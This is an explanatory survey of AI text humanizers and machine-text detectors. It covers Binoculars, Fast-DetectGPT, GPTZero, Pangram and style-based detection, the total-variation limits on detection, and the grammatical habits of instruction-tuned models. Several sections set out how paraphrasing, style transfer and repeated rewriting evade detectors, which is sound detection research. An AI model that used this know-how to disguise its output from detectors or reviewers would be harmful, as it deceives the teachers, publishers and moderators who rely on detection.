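# AI text humanizers: whether rewriting can make machine text statistically indistinguishable from human text

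## What humanizers do and how detectors work

An AI text humanizer is a prompt, model or commercial product that rewrites AI-generated text to seem written by a person. A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-generated. Teachers, recruiters, publishers and online moderators use detectors, which creates much of the demand for humanizers. A humanizer may be meant to convince human readers, detectors or both, and success with one does not guarantee success with the other. How well it can work depends on the traces the language model leaves in the text and any new ones the rewriting adds.

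### Next-word probabilities

Given the beginning of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on running detectors with proprietary models, gives an example in which the probabilities after the word "President" are 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald", with the rest spread over the other tokens in the vocabulary. To generate text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next position.

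A language model can also score text that somebody else wrote. It computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the text. With natural logarithms, the negative logarithm is 0.99 for "Joe", 2.2 for "Donald", and 6.9 for a token with one chance in a thousand. Low perplexity means that the model assigned high probabilities to most of the tokens.

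A base model has learned only to continue text, so if someone types a question, it may well continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then usually on preferences between alternative answers. ChatGPT and similar assistants use instruction-tuned models, so most AI text that people read comes from them. The further training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text, so a base model and its tuned version can assign different probabilities to the same sentence.

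### Four kinds of humanizer

The simplest humanizer is an instruction in the prompt. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the detector of that name, describes users who ask the model that wrote a text to remove the vocabulary and punctuation typical of AI. More elaborate prompts include samples of a person's writing. A research method called OUTFOX gives the model texts labeled with a detector's verdicts, so that the model can infer what passes as human. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, so any habits left by instruction tuning still affect the rewrite.

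A paraphraser is a separate model that rewords a text while trying to keep its meaning. The standard research example is DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that was trained on paired versions of paragraphs from novels. Its output stays close to the original in content but changes the vocabulary and sentence structure. An ordinary chatbot can also paraphrase on request, and translating a text into another language and back has a similar effect.

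Paraphrasing changes a text's wording without aiming for a particular style, while style transfer rewrites the text in the manner of a chosen author or group. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) uses TinyStyler as its example. TinyStyler is a small model, with 800 million parameters, that was trained on Reddit comments and imitates an author from a few excerpts.

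Commercial humanizers package some mixture of these methods as a web service. The product category dates from May 2023, when Bars Juhasz, a doctoral student at Loughborough University, released Undetectable AI with Christian Perry and Devan Leos. The detector GPTZero had appeared that January, and Undetectable AI combined its own detector with a rewriter. By the summer, researchers had found that its output was harder to detect. Buyers and detector companies can only guess how such services work. Adam and colleagues list as possibilities imitating sample texts, using models fine-tuned for the purpose, and stitching together similar sentences from a database of human writing.

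Since about 2000, researchers in adversarial stylometry have studied how someone such as a whistleblower might disguise their writing style through imitation, translation or deliberate obfuscation. They judge a disguise by whether the new text removes the identifying features, preserves the meaning and still reads as normal prose. Improving one of these tends to make another worse, and the evidence on humanizers shows the same trade-off.

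### Likelihood detectors

Detectors that work from wording alone fall into three families, which rely on likelihood, on training with labeled examples and on style. (Watermarks, which a developer builds into a model's word choices during generation, are a separate approach.)

Likelihood detectors use a language model to measure how probable a text is, on the premise that machine text follows the model's probabilities more closely than human text does. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fast-DetectGPT* that the two differ because a model learns the collective habits of everyone in its training data, whereas an individual chooses words to suit a meaning and a context. Researchers call these detectors zero-shot because they need no labeled examples of machine text.

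The obvious way to detect machine text is to flag anything with low perplexity. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows how this fails, using a few sentences that GPT-4 was asked to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector receives only the answer, and without the request that combination of words is very unlikely. The open model Falcon gave the passage a perplexity score of 2.20, well above the average for human text, so a plain perplexity test would have classified it as human.

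Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing the surprise of the text by the surprise one should expect from a machine in the same place:

*Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity*

The denominator uses two models, which give distributions *p* and *q* over possible next tokens at each position in the text. The cross-perplexity term for that position is −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), summed over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and the detector averages these terms over the text. Each term is independent of the token that actually appears at that position. An unusual subject raises both the numerator and the denominator, so it has little effect on the ratio. Hans and colleagues use Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct, because the method relies on the two models being more similar to each other than either is to a person. The detector classifies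 text scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, and the capybara passage scored 0.73.

Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's wording with other wordings that could have stood in its place. An earlier program, DetectGPT, made about a hundred slightly altered copies of a passage and checked whether the original was more probable than the copies. For machine text it usually is, while alterations to human text can move the probability either way. Each copy required a fresh run of the model. Bao and colleagues keep the passage fixed and draw alternatives for each position from the distribution that the model has already computed there, 10,000 of them by default. The score is

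*curvature = (log-probability of the passage − average for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation of the alternatives*

Fast-DetectGPT compares a passage's probability under a language model with the probability of alternative word choices sampled from a model. Scores for human passages cluster near 0 and those for machine passages near 3. The earlier DetectGPT produced its alternatives by repeatedly rewriting parts of the passage with a second model. Replacing that step with sampling cut the computing time on one set of news texts from about 22 hours to four minutes.

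Suppose the model offers the same four words at every position, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A twenty-word text that always uses the most likely word scores 3.35. One that uses the four words ten, six, three and one times, matching those probabilities, scores 0. The method therefore depends on generators choosing likely words more often than the scoring model's probabilities predict. It also works better on longer texts, because quadrupling the length doubles the score if the pattern of word choice stays the same.

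### Trained classifiers

To build a trained classifier, developers take an existing language model and adjust its weights using labeled human and machine documents until it gives a good estimate of the probability that a document is machine-made. They don't specify which features it should use, so it can find patterns that no formula would capture, but it can also learn differences unrelated to who wrote the text. Adam and colleagues found a collection of scientific papers in which a human text was all in lower case, with stray spaces around the punctuation, and its AI counterpart was not. A classifier trained on such files could score well by detecting the spaces.

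*RADAR* (2023) trains a detector and a humanizer against each other. A language model generates AI texts by completing the openings of human texts, and the humanizer paraphrases them. The detector trains on the human texts, the AI texts and the paraphrased AI texts, while the humanizer trains to produce wording that the detector classifies as human.

GPTZero began as a likelihood-based detector. Edward Tian, then a Princeton undergraduate, built the first version on perplexity and "burstiness", the variation between one sentence and the next. The company switched to a trained classifier in autumn 2023, though some papers still describe the older method, including *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (2025). The current system was trained on more than 28 million documents, over half of them news. It classifies a text as human, AI or mixed, and divides the AI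 class into pure AI text, AI text that a model has paraphrased, and human text that a model has polished. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in two-way detectors, where a score of 50% could mean that half the text is certainly AI or that there is an even chance all of it is. A second part of the model scores each sentence separately.

GPTZero's developers also train it on humanized text. They cover four levels of attack: prompts, paraphrasers such as DIPPER, commercial services, and word substitutions chosen with full access to the detector's weights. Developers are therefore likely to train detectors on the output of any humanizer that becomes popular.

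Pangram, a detector from a Brooklyn company founded in 2023, depends mostly on how its developers choose training examples. For each human document, they have a language model write a counterpart with closely matching content, so that the classifier cannot use subject matter to tell the two apart. They then run an early version of the classifier on a large amount of additional human writing. They add any document it wrongly flags to the training set, along with a new machine counterpart, and train again. This concentrates the training on human prose that resembles AI prose, which is where false positives come from. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 version, built to better separate AI edits from human writing within one document.

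A newer approach, outside these families, uses general-purpose models as detectors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tests such models, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, alongside Pangram 4.1. Their cost ranges from $1.39 per thousand documents for one of Meta's models to $89 for a very large one from Qwen.

### Style-based detectors

Style-based detectors treat the language model as one more author to identify. They use a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts by the same author lie close together whatever their subject. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes an embedding trained on Reddit comments by five million people. Training moves the embeddings of samples that one person wrote at different times closer together, and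 moves those of samples by different people further apart. This stage uses no machine text, but the features that separate human authors from each other also separated humans from models, and one model from another.

To use such a detector, someone collects a handful of texts known to come from a given model, as a teacher might by prompting it for a few essays. The program computes the embedding of these examples and of the suspect text, then measures the angle between the two. A small angle (a high "cosine similarity") suggests a common source. The texts in the 2024 experiments were about as long as a social media post, and pooling several of them worked best, since a habit such as favoring a rare word shows only with repetition.

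Style is hard to separate from subject because each person tends to write about the same things. One remedy is to train on harder pairs, such as texts by one author on two topics and texts by two authors on the same topic. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) instead trains a model to turn a paraphrase back into its original. The paraphrase already contains the content, so the model mostly has to supply the style.

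Comparisons between style-based and likelihood detectors are somewhat uneven. The version of StyleDetect in the 2025 paper by Rivera Soto and colleagues receives 100 examples from the model whose text it must recognize, while Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT receive none. The researchers acknowledge this advantage and add a control that receives the same 100 examples but compares meaning instead of style.

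### Measuring a detector

Most detectors output a score, and the user needs a threshold above which to label a text as AI-generated. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. The share of human texts flagged is the false-positive rate.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score human text higher. Researchers can instead fix the false-positive rate, often at 1%, and report the share of machine texts caught at that threshold. This detection rate is closer to what a school or publisher experiences, because the AUROC also includes thresholds nobody would use, such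 as one that flags a fifth of human texts.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the invented scores below, higher scores mean more machine-like text, and a threshold just under 100 wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 100 human texts | 1, 2, 3 and so on to 100 | the same |
| Scores of 10 machine texts | seven at 120, three at 0 | five at 120, five at 90.5 |
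| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 70% | 50% |

Before the rewriting, seven machine texts score higher than all 100 human texts and three score higher than none, so the machine text scores higher in 700 of the 1,000 pairings. Afterward, five score higher than all 100 human texts and the other five score higher than 90 each, which raises the total to 950. The ranking is much better, but two more machine texts fall below the threshold.

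Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, observed this with real detectors. When DIPPER paraphrased the machine texts, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% to 68%. Judged by AUROC alone, paraphrasing would seem to have made the texts easier to detect. Hans and colleagues had earlier warned that AUROC is often uncorrelated with the detection rate at false-positive rates below 1%, and they reported their own results at 0.01%.

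Detector makers' headline figures need the same care. Glickenhaus and colleagues give Pangram 4 an AUROC of 0.9916, a false-positive rate of 0.0041% and a false-negative rate (machine texts missed) of 0.3396%. These figures cannot all describe one threshold on one set of scores, because a detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.9965. They most likely come from different test sets or different outputs of the system. Pangram's website also advertises 99.98% accuracy, but the accuracy figure varies from page to page, according to *Pangram 4*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel AI.

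Binoculars did much worse in a competitor's test than in its original evaluation. Hans and colleagues reported in 2024 that it detected over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Adam and colleagues at GPTZero tested it on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 42% of essays and no scientific abstracts, and its AUROC on the abstracts was 0.40. GPTZero detected at least 97% of every kind of text. Newer generators probably explain part of Binoculars' drop, since a likelihood detector works best when its scoring models resemble the model that wrote the text. But GPTZero's team also ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama-2 models instead of the recommended Falcon pair. An appendix to their report describes some of the test sets as smaller collections from older generators, so it is unclear exactly which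 texts produced the figures.

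## What statistical indistinguishability means and what theory allows

People who call humanized text "undetectable" may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a particular detector fails on it. A stronger claim is that every practical detector fails, including any that someone could build with realistic data and computing power. The strongest claim, statistical indistinguishability, is that the humanizer's output and human writing have the same distribution, so every possible text is as likely to come from one as from the other.

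The failure of one detector is weak evidence for the stronger claims. Binoculars missed all the AI-written scientific abstracts that GPTZero easily caught, so the abstracts did differ from human ones, but in a way that Binoculars didn't measure. But if two distributions are identical, every detector fails, whatever it measures.

### The limit on any detector

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event here is any set of texts, such as all those that begin with a question. TV runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap.

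Suppose that every text opens in one of three ways. People use the three openings 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a model uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the texts are otherwise alike. The two sources' probabilities for any set of openings differ by at most 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. If half the texts come from each source, the best possible detector attributes each text to whichever source is more likely to produce it. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that this detector's error rate is ½(1 − TV), or 45% in this example. No classifier can have a lower error rate, because the errors come from texts that both sources produce. Perfect detection would be possible only if people never wrote anything the model could write.

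Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUROC. A detector with a fixed threshold flags a certain set of texts, and its detection rate and false-positive rate are the probabilities that the machine and human distributions give to that set. TV is the largest possible difference between two such probabilities, so

*detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV*

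The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. That curve can't rise above a line that starts at a height of TV, climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the unit square. Both of the triangle's short sides have length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting this from 1 gives

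*AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2*

For TV = 0.1 the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, and for TV = 0.5 it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.5, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts must miss at least 49% of machine texts. To catch 90% of machine texts at the same false positive rate, it needs a TV of at least 0.89.

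The best detector may not reach these limits. With the three openings, its AUROC would be 0.565, below the limit of 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues construct a case in which the best detector does reach the limit. In that case, a share of the machine texts equal to TV are texts nobody would write, and the machine never produces an equal share of what people do write. Real machine and human texts are unlikely to differ in this way. In general, the best detector's AUROC lies between ½ + TV/2 and the limit.

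The inequality also means that a working detector proves a minimum difference between the two distributions. If a detector catches 97% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human texts, TV between those two collections must be at least 0.96. A detector's failure, however, doesn't put an upper limit on TV.

### Evidence from several documents

The limit depends on how much text the detector examines at once. If it examines one essay at a time, TV is the distance between the distributions of single human and machine essays. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector often has more text to examine, such as all the posts from one social media account. They proved that unless the human and machine distributions are identical, a detector can tell them apart given enough independent samples.

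The proof relies on counting. A detector counts how many texts fall in the set where the two distributions differ most, which in the earlier example is the texts with the first opening. Among 1,000 posts, a person would use that opening about 500 times and the model about 600 times, so the detector can attribute the account to the model if the count is above 550. For *n* samples, the chance of an error in either direction is at most exp(−*n*TV²/2), which here is 0.7%, even though the same difference is nearly useless for judging one post.

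From this Chakraborty and colleagues derive the number of samples that is enough to reach a target AUROC, *A*:

*n = ln(2 ÷ (1 − A)) ÷ TV²*

With TV = 0.1 and a target of 0.95, about 370 samples are needed. Halving TV quadruples the number. However, the derivation has a gap because it assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC limit of Sadasivan and colleagues. That detector achieves the largest possible difference between detection rate and false-positive rate at one threshold, but not necessarily at every threshold. Using its guaranteed minimum AUROC of ½ + TV/2 instead, about 600 samples are certain to be enough. The main conclusion holds because this number also grows with the inverse square of TV.

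The number of documents a detector needs depends on how the difference between machine and human text is spread. Suppose one machine text in ten contains a phrase that no person would use, and the other nine are exactly like human text. TV is again 0.1, but a detector that checks 22 machine documents has a 90% chance of finding the phrase at least once, with no false positives.

A more typical case is a detector whose scores differ slightly on average. Suppose human and machine scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the machine average is higher by 0.2 standard deviations. For a single document, the AUROC is then about 0.56. If the detector instead averages the scores of 50 independent documents from each source, the gap stays the same, but the spread of the averaged scores is smaller by a factor of √50, or about seven. The gap is then 1.41 standard deviations, and the AUROC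 is 0.84.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on sets of 50 documents from the same source would still support few accusations. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would catch 18% of machine sources, compared with 1.7% from a single document. Catching 90% would take about 330 documents from each source.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two samples from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved as the texts got longer. Their estimates of TV from the frequencies of short word sequences are less convincing. The implied AUROC of the best detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences, but most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection of 500 passages. Even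 two sets of human passages would therefore seem to have little in common, which probably explains part of the rise.

The two groups' theorems are compatible, as Schnell points out. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the distributions approach each other, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector can extract from the remaining difference. Rivera Soto and colleagues have since observed this accumulation of evidence in a rewriter built to imitate individual authors. Its output passed as human when documents were tested one at a time but became detectable as more were tested together.

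### Whether the samples are independent

Sadasivan and colleagues object that independent samples are hard to get. Sentences in one document depend on each other, a teacher can't ask a student to write an assignment fifty times, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples. It models a text as a series of topics, where sentences depend on each other within a topic but not across topics. The number of samples needed rises with the number of sentences per topic and the strength of their dependence. But a writer's habits carry across topics, so sentences on different topics are not really independent either.

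In the earlier example, the scores differed by 0.2 standard deviations. If the scores of any two documents from the same source also have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 50 documents gives an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.84, and no number of documents raises it above 0.67. This correlation could come from a person's lasting habits or from an AI account reusing the same prompt. Averaging removes the variation between documents from the same source, but not the lasting differences between sources, such as one person's natural tendency to write like a model. The detector would need another feature to improve further.

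Similarly, Schnell notes that extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but the detector's error doesn't have to fall toward zero as documents get longer. For example, if a person and a model write different opening paragraphs and then copy the same standard contract, the contract text gives no evidence of which one wrote the opening.

Mixed authorship also makes machine text harder to detect. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the counting argument to machine text that contains a human-like share, α. This share reduces the total variation distance between human and machine text from TV to (1 − α)TV per sample. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so text that is half human-like requires four times as many as text with no human-like share.

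### Whose writing counts as human

Texts by a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language follow different distributions. Schnell therefore replaces the single human distribution with a family of human sources, and the single AI distribution with a family of AI sources that vary with the model, the prompt and any later editing. A detector for general use has to separate every plausible pair of human and AI sources, and good performance on one pair is weak evidence of good performance on the others.

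Sadasivan and colleagues' inequality holds for any group of writers. Suppose the TV between a model's texts and those of some group of students is 0.1. A detector that catches 90% of the model's texts must then wrongly flag at least 80% of that group's texts, even if its false-positive rate across all students is low.

An extreme case shows how an overall rate can hide this. Suppose a hundred people write equal amounts in styles that never overlap, and a humanizer reproduces one person's style perfectly. The TV between the humanizer's output and the whole population's writing is 0.99. A detector could flag all of the humanizer's output with a false-positive rate of only 1%, but every false positive would be text by the person it imitates. The detector would look excellent by the usual measures even though it can't distinguish the humanizer from that person.

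Whether a humanizer's output is statistically indistinguishable from human text thus depends on which human text it is compared with. The output could match one author but differ greatly from human writing in general, or match human writing in general but be easy to tell from the earlier essays of the student who handed it in. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that because human writing has no single style, a rewriter trained only to avoid looking like a machine has no particular human style to aim for.

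### Whether anyone can compute the best detector

The best possible detector compares the probability of a text under the machine distribution with its probability under the human one. Nobody can calculate either probability exactly. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that developers can query AI systems and so, in principle, learn the machine distribution, but they have no comparable way to generate human writing on demand. In practice, even the machine distribution is uncertain, because developers don't know which prompt or humanizer a user chose.

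This means text could escape every practical detector even though its distribution is very different from the human one. For example, language models usually choose tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. For a fixed prompt and a 64-bit seed, a model can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different texts. These are a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and a person would almost never write one of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who developed a well-known watermark, argued that the TV between human and machine text is therefore close to 1, which would make the AUROC limit meaningless.

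Sadasivan and colleagues accept the premise but answer that no detector could use this difference, since it would have to recover the seed. They define a computational version of TV that counts only events a program can check in a reasonable time. With a strong generator, pseudorandomness raises the AUROC limit for practical detectors only negligibly. A watermark changes this because it gives the detector a secret key that makes it easy to check for a pattern.

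A humanizer's output could differ from human text in ways that current detectors don't measure but a better detector might. If the output evades every detector available today, that supports the claim that practical detectors fail, but it can't establish that the output has the same distribution as human text.

### Whether better models approach human text

Sadasivan and colleagues predict that detection will get harder because they assume that more capable models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) from human text. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to test, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly. They offer two experiments.

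In the first experiment, they generated three-token sequences from a known artificial distribution and trained small neural networks on them. The exact TV was lower for larger networks. In the second, they compared web pages with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. To make the problem manageable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each token with its group's label. The estimated TV again fell with model size, at every sequence length they tried.

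The GPT-2 result has two limitations. Replacing tokens with five labels discards most differences in wording, so the true distance could be much larger than the estimate. GPT-2 is also a base model, and instruction tuning may move a model's output away from ordinary human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that a good writing assistant could have a "better (and different)" distribution than the people it helps.

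*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls detection "a transient phenomenon". It presents convergence with human text as the intended goal of training, while acknowledging that the way models calculate token probabilities may prevent an exact match. Its argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much worse a model predicts human text than the true human distribution would. A result called Pinsker's inequality limits TV in terms of this divergence:

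*TV ≤ √(KL ÷ 2)*

TV must approach zero as the divergence does. But a document's divergence is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. If each of 500 tokens contributes 0.001 on average, the total is 0.5 and TV can be at most 0.5. If each contributes 0.01, the total is 5 and the formula gives a limit of 1.58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. A model's text can therefore be very close to human text at each word and still be easy to detect over a page.

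### Where repeated rewriting leads

A humanizer could make machine text resemble human text even if the original model's output doesn't. Sadasivan and colleagues apply their limit on detection to this case by comparing the distribution of a paraphraser's versions of a passage with the distribution of versions people would write. If the paraphraser brings the two distributions closer together, detection gets harder. Their theorem doesn't establish whether a paraphraser will bring them closer.

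If human and machine texts go through the same paraphraser, the outputs can't be easier to tell apart than the originals were. But a detector normally has to distinguish rewritten machine text from unaltered human text, and rewriting can make that easier. A paraphraser that replaced every input with the same sentence would erase all trace of the original author, but its output would be easy to spot. Shill and Nandi conclude that DIPPER, a real paraphraser, adds its own signature instead of removing the generator's.

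Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) analyze repeated rewriting of a text in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*. They start from a response with a fixed number of sentences, each with a finite list of acceptable phrasings. At each step, the rewriter picks a sentence at random and chooses a phrasing for it, favoring those that make the whole text more probable under a scoring language model. The parameter β controls how strongly it favors them. At β = 0 the rewriter is equally likely to choose any phrasing, and as β increases it chooses the more probable ones more often.

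They prove that the distribution of the text approaches a fixed destination at an exponential rate, whatever the starting text was. In the simplest version, where the score of each sentence is unaffected by the others, the distance from this destination after *k* steps is at most

*n × exp(−τk/n)*

where *n* is the number of sentences and τ is the share of proposed changes that the rewriter accepts. A 20-sentence text comes within 0.05 of the destination after 120 steps if the rewriter accepts every change, or 240 if it accepts half. Stricter checks on meaning or quality therefore slow the process down.

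The distribution that repeated rewriting approaches depends only on the scoring model, β and the permitted phrasings. It need not resemble human writing, and more rounds only bring the text closer to what this particular rewriter tends to produce. To make it match human writing, Ponde and colleagues assume that a single value of β reproduces the human distribution exactly for every subject. They note that this doesn't follow from training the scoring model on human text. If the assumption holds, the rewriter can estimate β from samples of human writing. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. With a fixed set of samples, the estimate will usually be slightly off, so the text settles near the human distribution instead of on it, and an extra round of rewriting can move it further away.

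The model also simplifies the humanizer's task. The rewriter can't split, merge or reorder sentences, and the human texts in the comparison must express the same ideas in the same order. The analysis therefore excludes differences in what people include or how they organize an argument.

Ponde and colleagues then drop the assumption about β and let the rewriter learn directly from human responses to the same prompt. The number of responses required for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of possible texts. With 20 sentences and only three phrasings for each, there are about 3.5 billion possible texts, so the guarantee would require billions of human responses to one prompt. A rewriter might need far fewer, but only if human texts share some regularity that it can learn from a small sample.

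## What instructions to write like a human change in the text

Researchers can study the effect of telling a model to write like a person by counting words and grammatical constructions in large collections of human and machine text, without running a detector. If human and machine text had the same distribution, every construction would be equally common in both and would vary equally from one text to the next. A reliable difference in a single feature is therefore enough to show that the two are statistically distinguishable. Even if they match on every feature counted, they could still differ in others.

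### Grammar and vocabulary

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, blogs, academic papers and transcripts of speech. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two sizes of Llama 3. After the researchers removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models.

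They counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The largest differences for GPT-4o included these:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate ÷ human rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | She left, slamming the door | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | That he lied is obvious | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalization | "destruction" instead of "destroy" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
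| Phrasal coordination | wind and rain | 1.9 | 0.81 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry," which appeared in 23% of its outputs, at 155 times. People use these words mostly in fiction, but GPT-4o used them in many other genres too.

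The Llama base models used most features at close to human rates, while their instruction-tuned versions differed from human text in many of the same ways as GPT-4o. Larger models were no closer to human text than smaller ones. These results suggest that instruction tuning produces the style, although the comparison between base and tuned models relies on Llama alone because OpenAI hasn't released an untuned GPT-4o.

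A classifier trained on the feature counts assigned each text to one of the seven sources. It mistook 4.2% of machine texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for machine ones. These error rates mean that the total variation distance (TV) between the human passages and the six models' pooled output is at least about 0.86 (0.958 − 0.098). Classifiers that only separated human text from one model's text were typically 93–98% accurate. A simpler type of classifier was about as accurate on the tuned models but only around 75% accurate on the base models.

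These differences don't hold for all machine text. When Reinhart and colleagues applied their classifiers to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers trained on the base models did no better than guessing. Some differences even reverse. Studies reviewed in *"It is important to consult" a linguist* found that AI sentences were longer than human ones and less variable in length. But *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found that people wrote longer sentences than early Llama, Falcon and Mistral models. People also used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns than those models, the reverse of what researchers usually find with today's assistants.

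### Current models

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured text from nine recent models, including GPT-5.6 and the Claude 5 family, in conversation, coding and essays. They did not tell the models to sound human, so their results describe the prose a humanizer prompt has to change. Compared with human text, all nine models used more word pairs that never occur in a human reference corpus. They also more often used verbs that normally need a living subject with an inanimate one, as when a problem "bites". Most of them used more nouns in a row (one Claude model produced "horror movie soundtrack generator") and put grammatically related words further apart.

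The human comparison texts were only roughly equivalent in two of the settings, conversation (film subtitles) and coding (Stack Exchange posts). The essays are a better match, because the models and 2,934 students with high marks answered the same assignments. In the essays too, most of the current models used rare word pairs and the unusual subjects more often than the students did.

Machine text can contain an excess of rare word pairs and still be predictable in the sense that likelihood detectors rely on. Those detectors measure predictability with a language model, whereas Clark and colleagues measured it against counts from human writing. A phrase that few people would write can still be highly probable under a model trained similarly to the one that produced it.

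To test whether the subject matter required these constructions, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back. The translations expressed roughly the same content with fewer rare pairs and fewer inanimate subjects, so the models had used these constructions when more ordinary wording was available. In the Olmo family of open models, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model, and larger still in the version trained to reason.

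Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code is responsible, because it rewards correct answers and favors compressed language. They tested the mechanism on a small Qwen model that turned structured descriptions of events into sentences. When training penalized length, the model began to drop the optional word "that", even in constructions it hadn't practiced. In runs where nothing kept it close to its original behavior, it dropped the word more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on context. The experiment shows that a length penalty can produce this habit, but not that it did so in the commercial models, whose training is private.

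Developers can also reduce such habits. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, although the 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate in only eight. A catalog of differences can therefore become outdated with the next release. *LLM style*, an annotated bibliography by Reinhart, describes a study in which GPT-4o's text expressed more approval and admiration than human academic writing, while GPT-5's text was emotionally flatter.

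### Variety across texts

A model could match the human average on every feature and still be detectable because its texts are too similar to each other. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) therefore compare a model's stylistic shift with the normal difference between two consecutive passages by the same person. They argue that a model whose continuations vary much less than human ones also fails to simulate human language.

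Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, test averages and variety together. They represent each text by its counts of 67 grammatical features, and compute how similar any two texts are from those counts. The distance between a human and a machine collection is then

*MMD² = average similarity within the human texts + average similarity within the machine texts − 2 × average similarity between human and machine texts*

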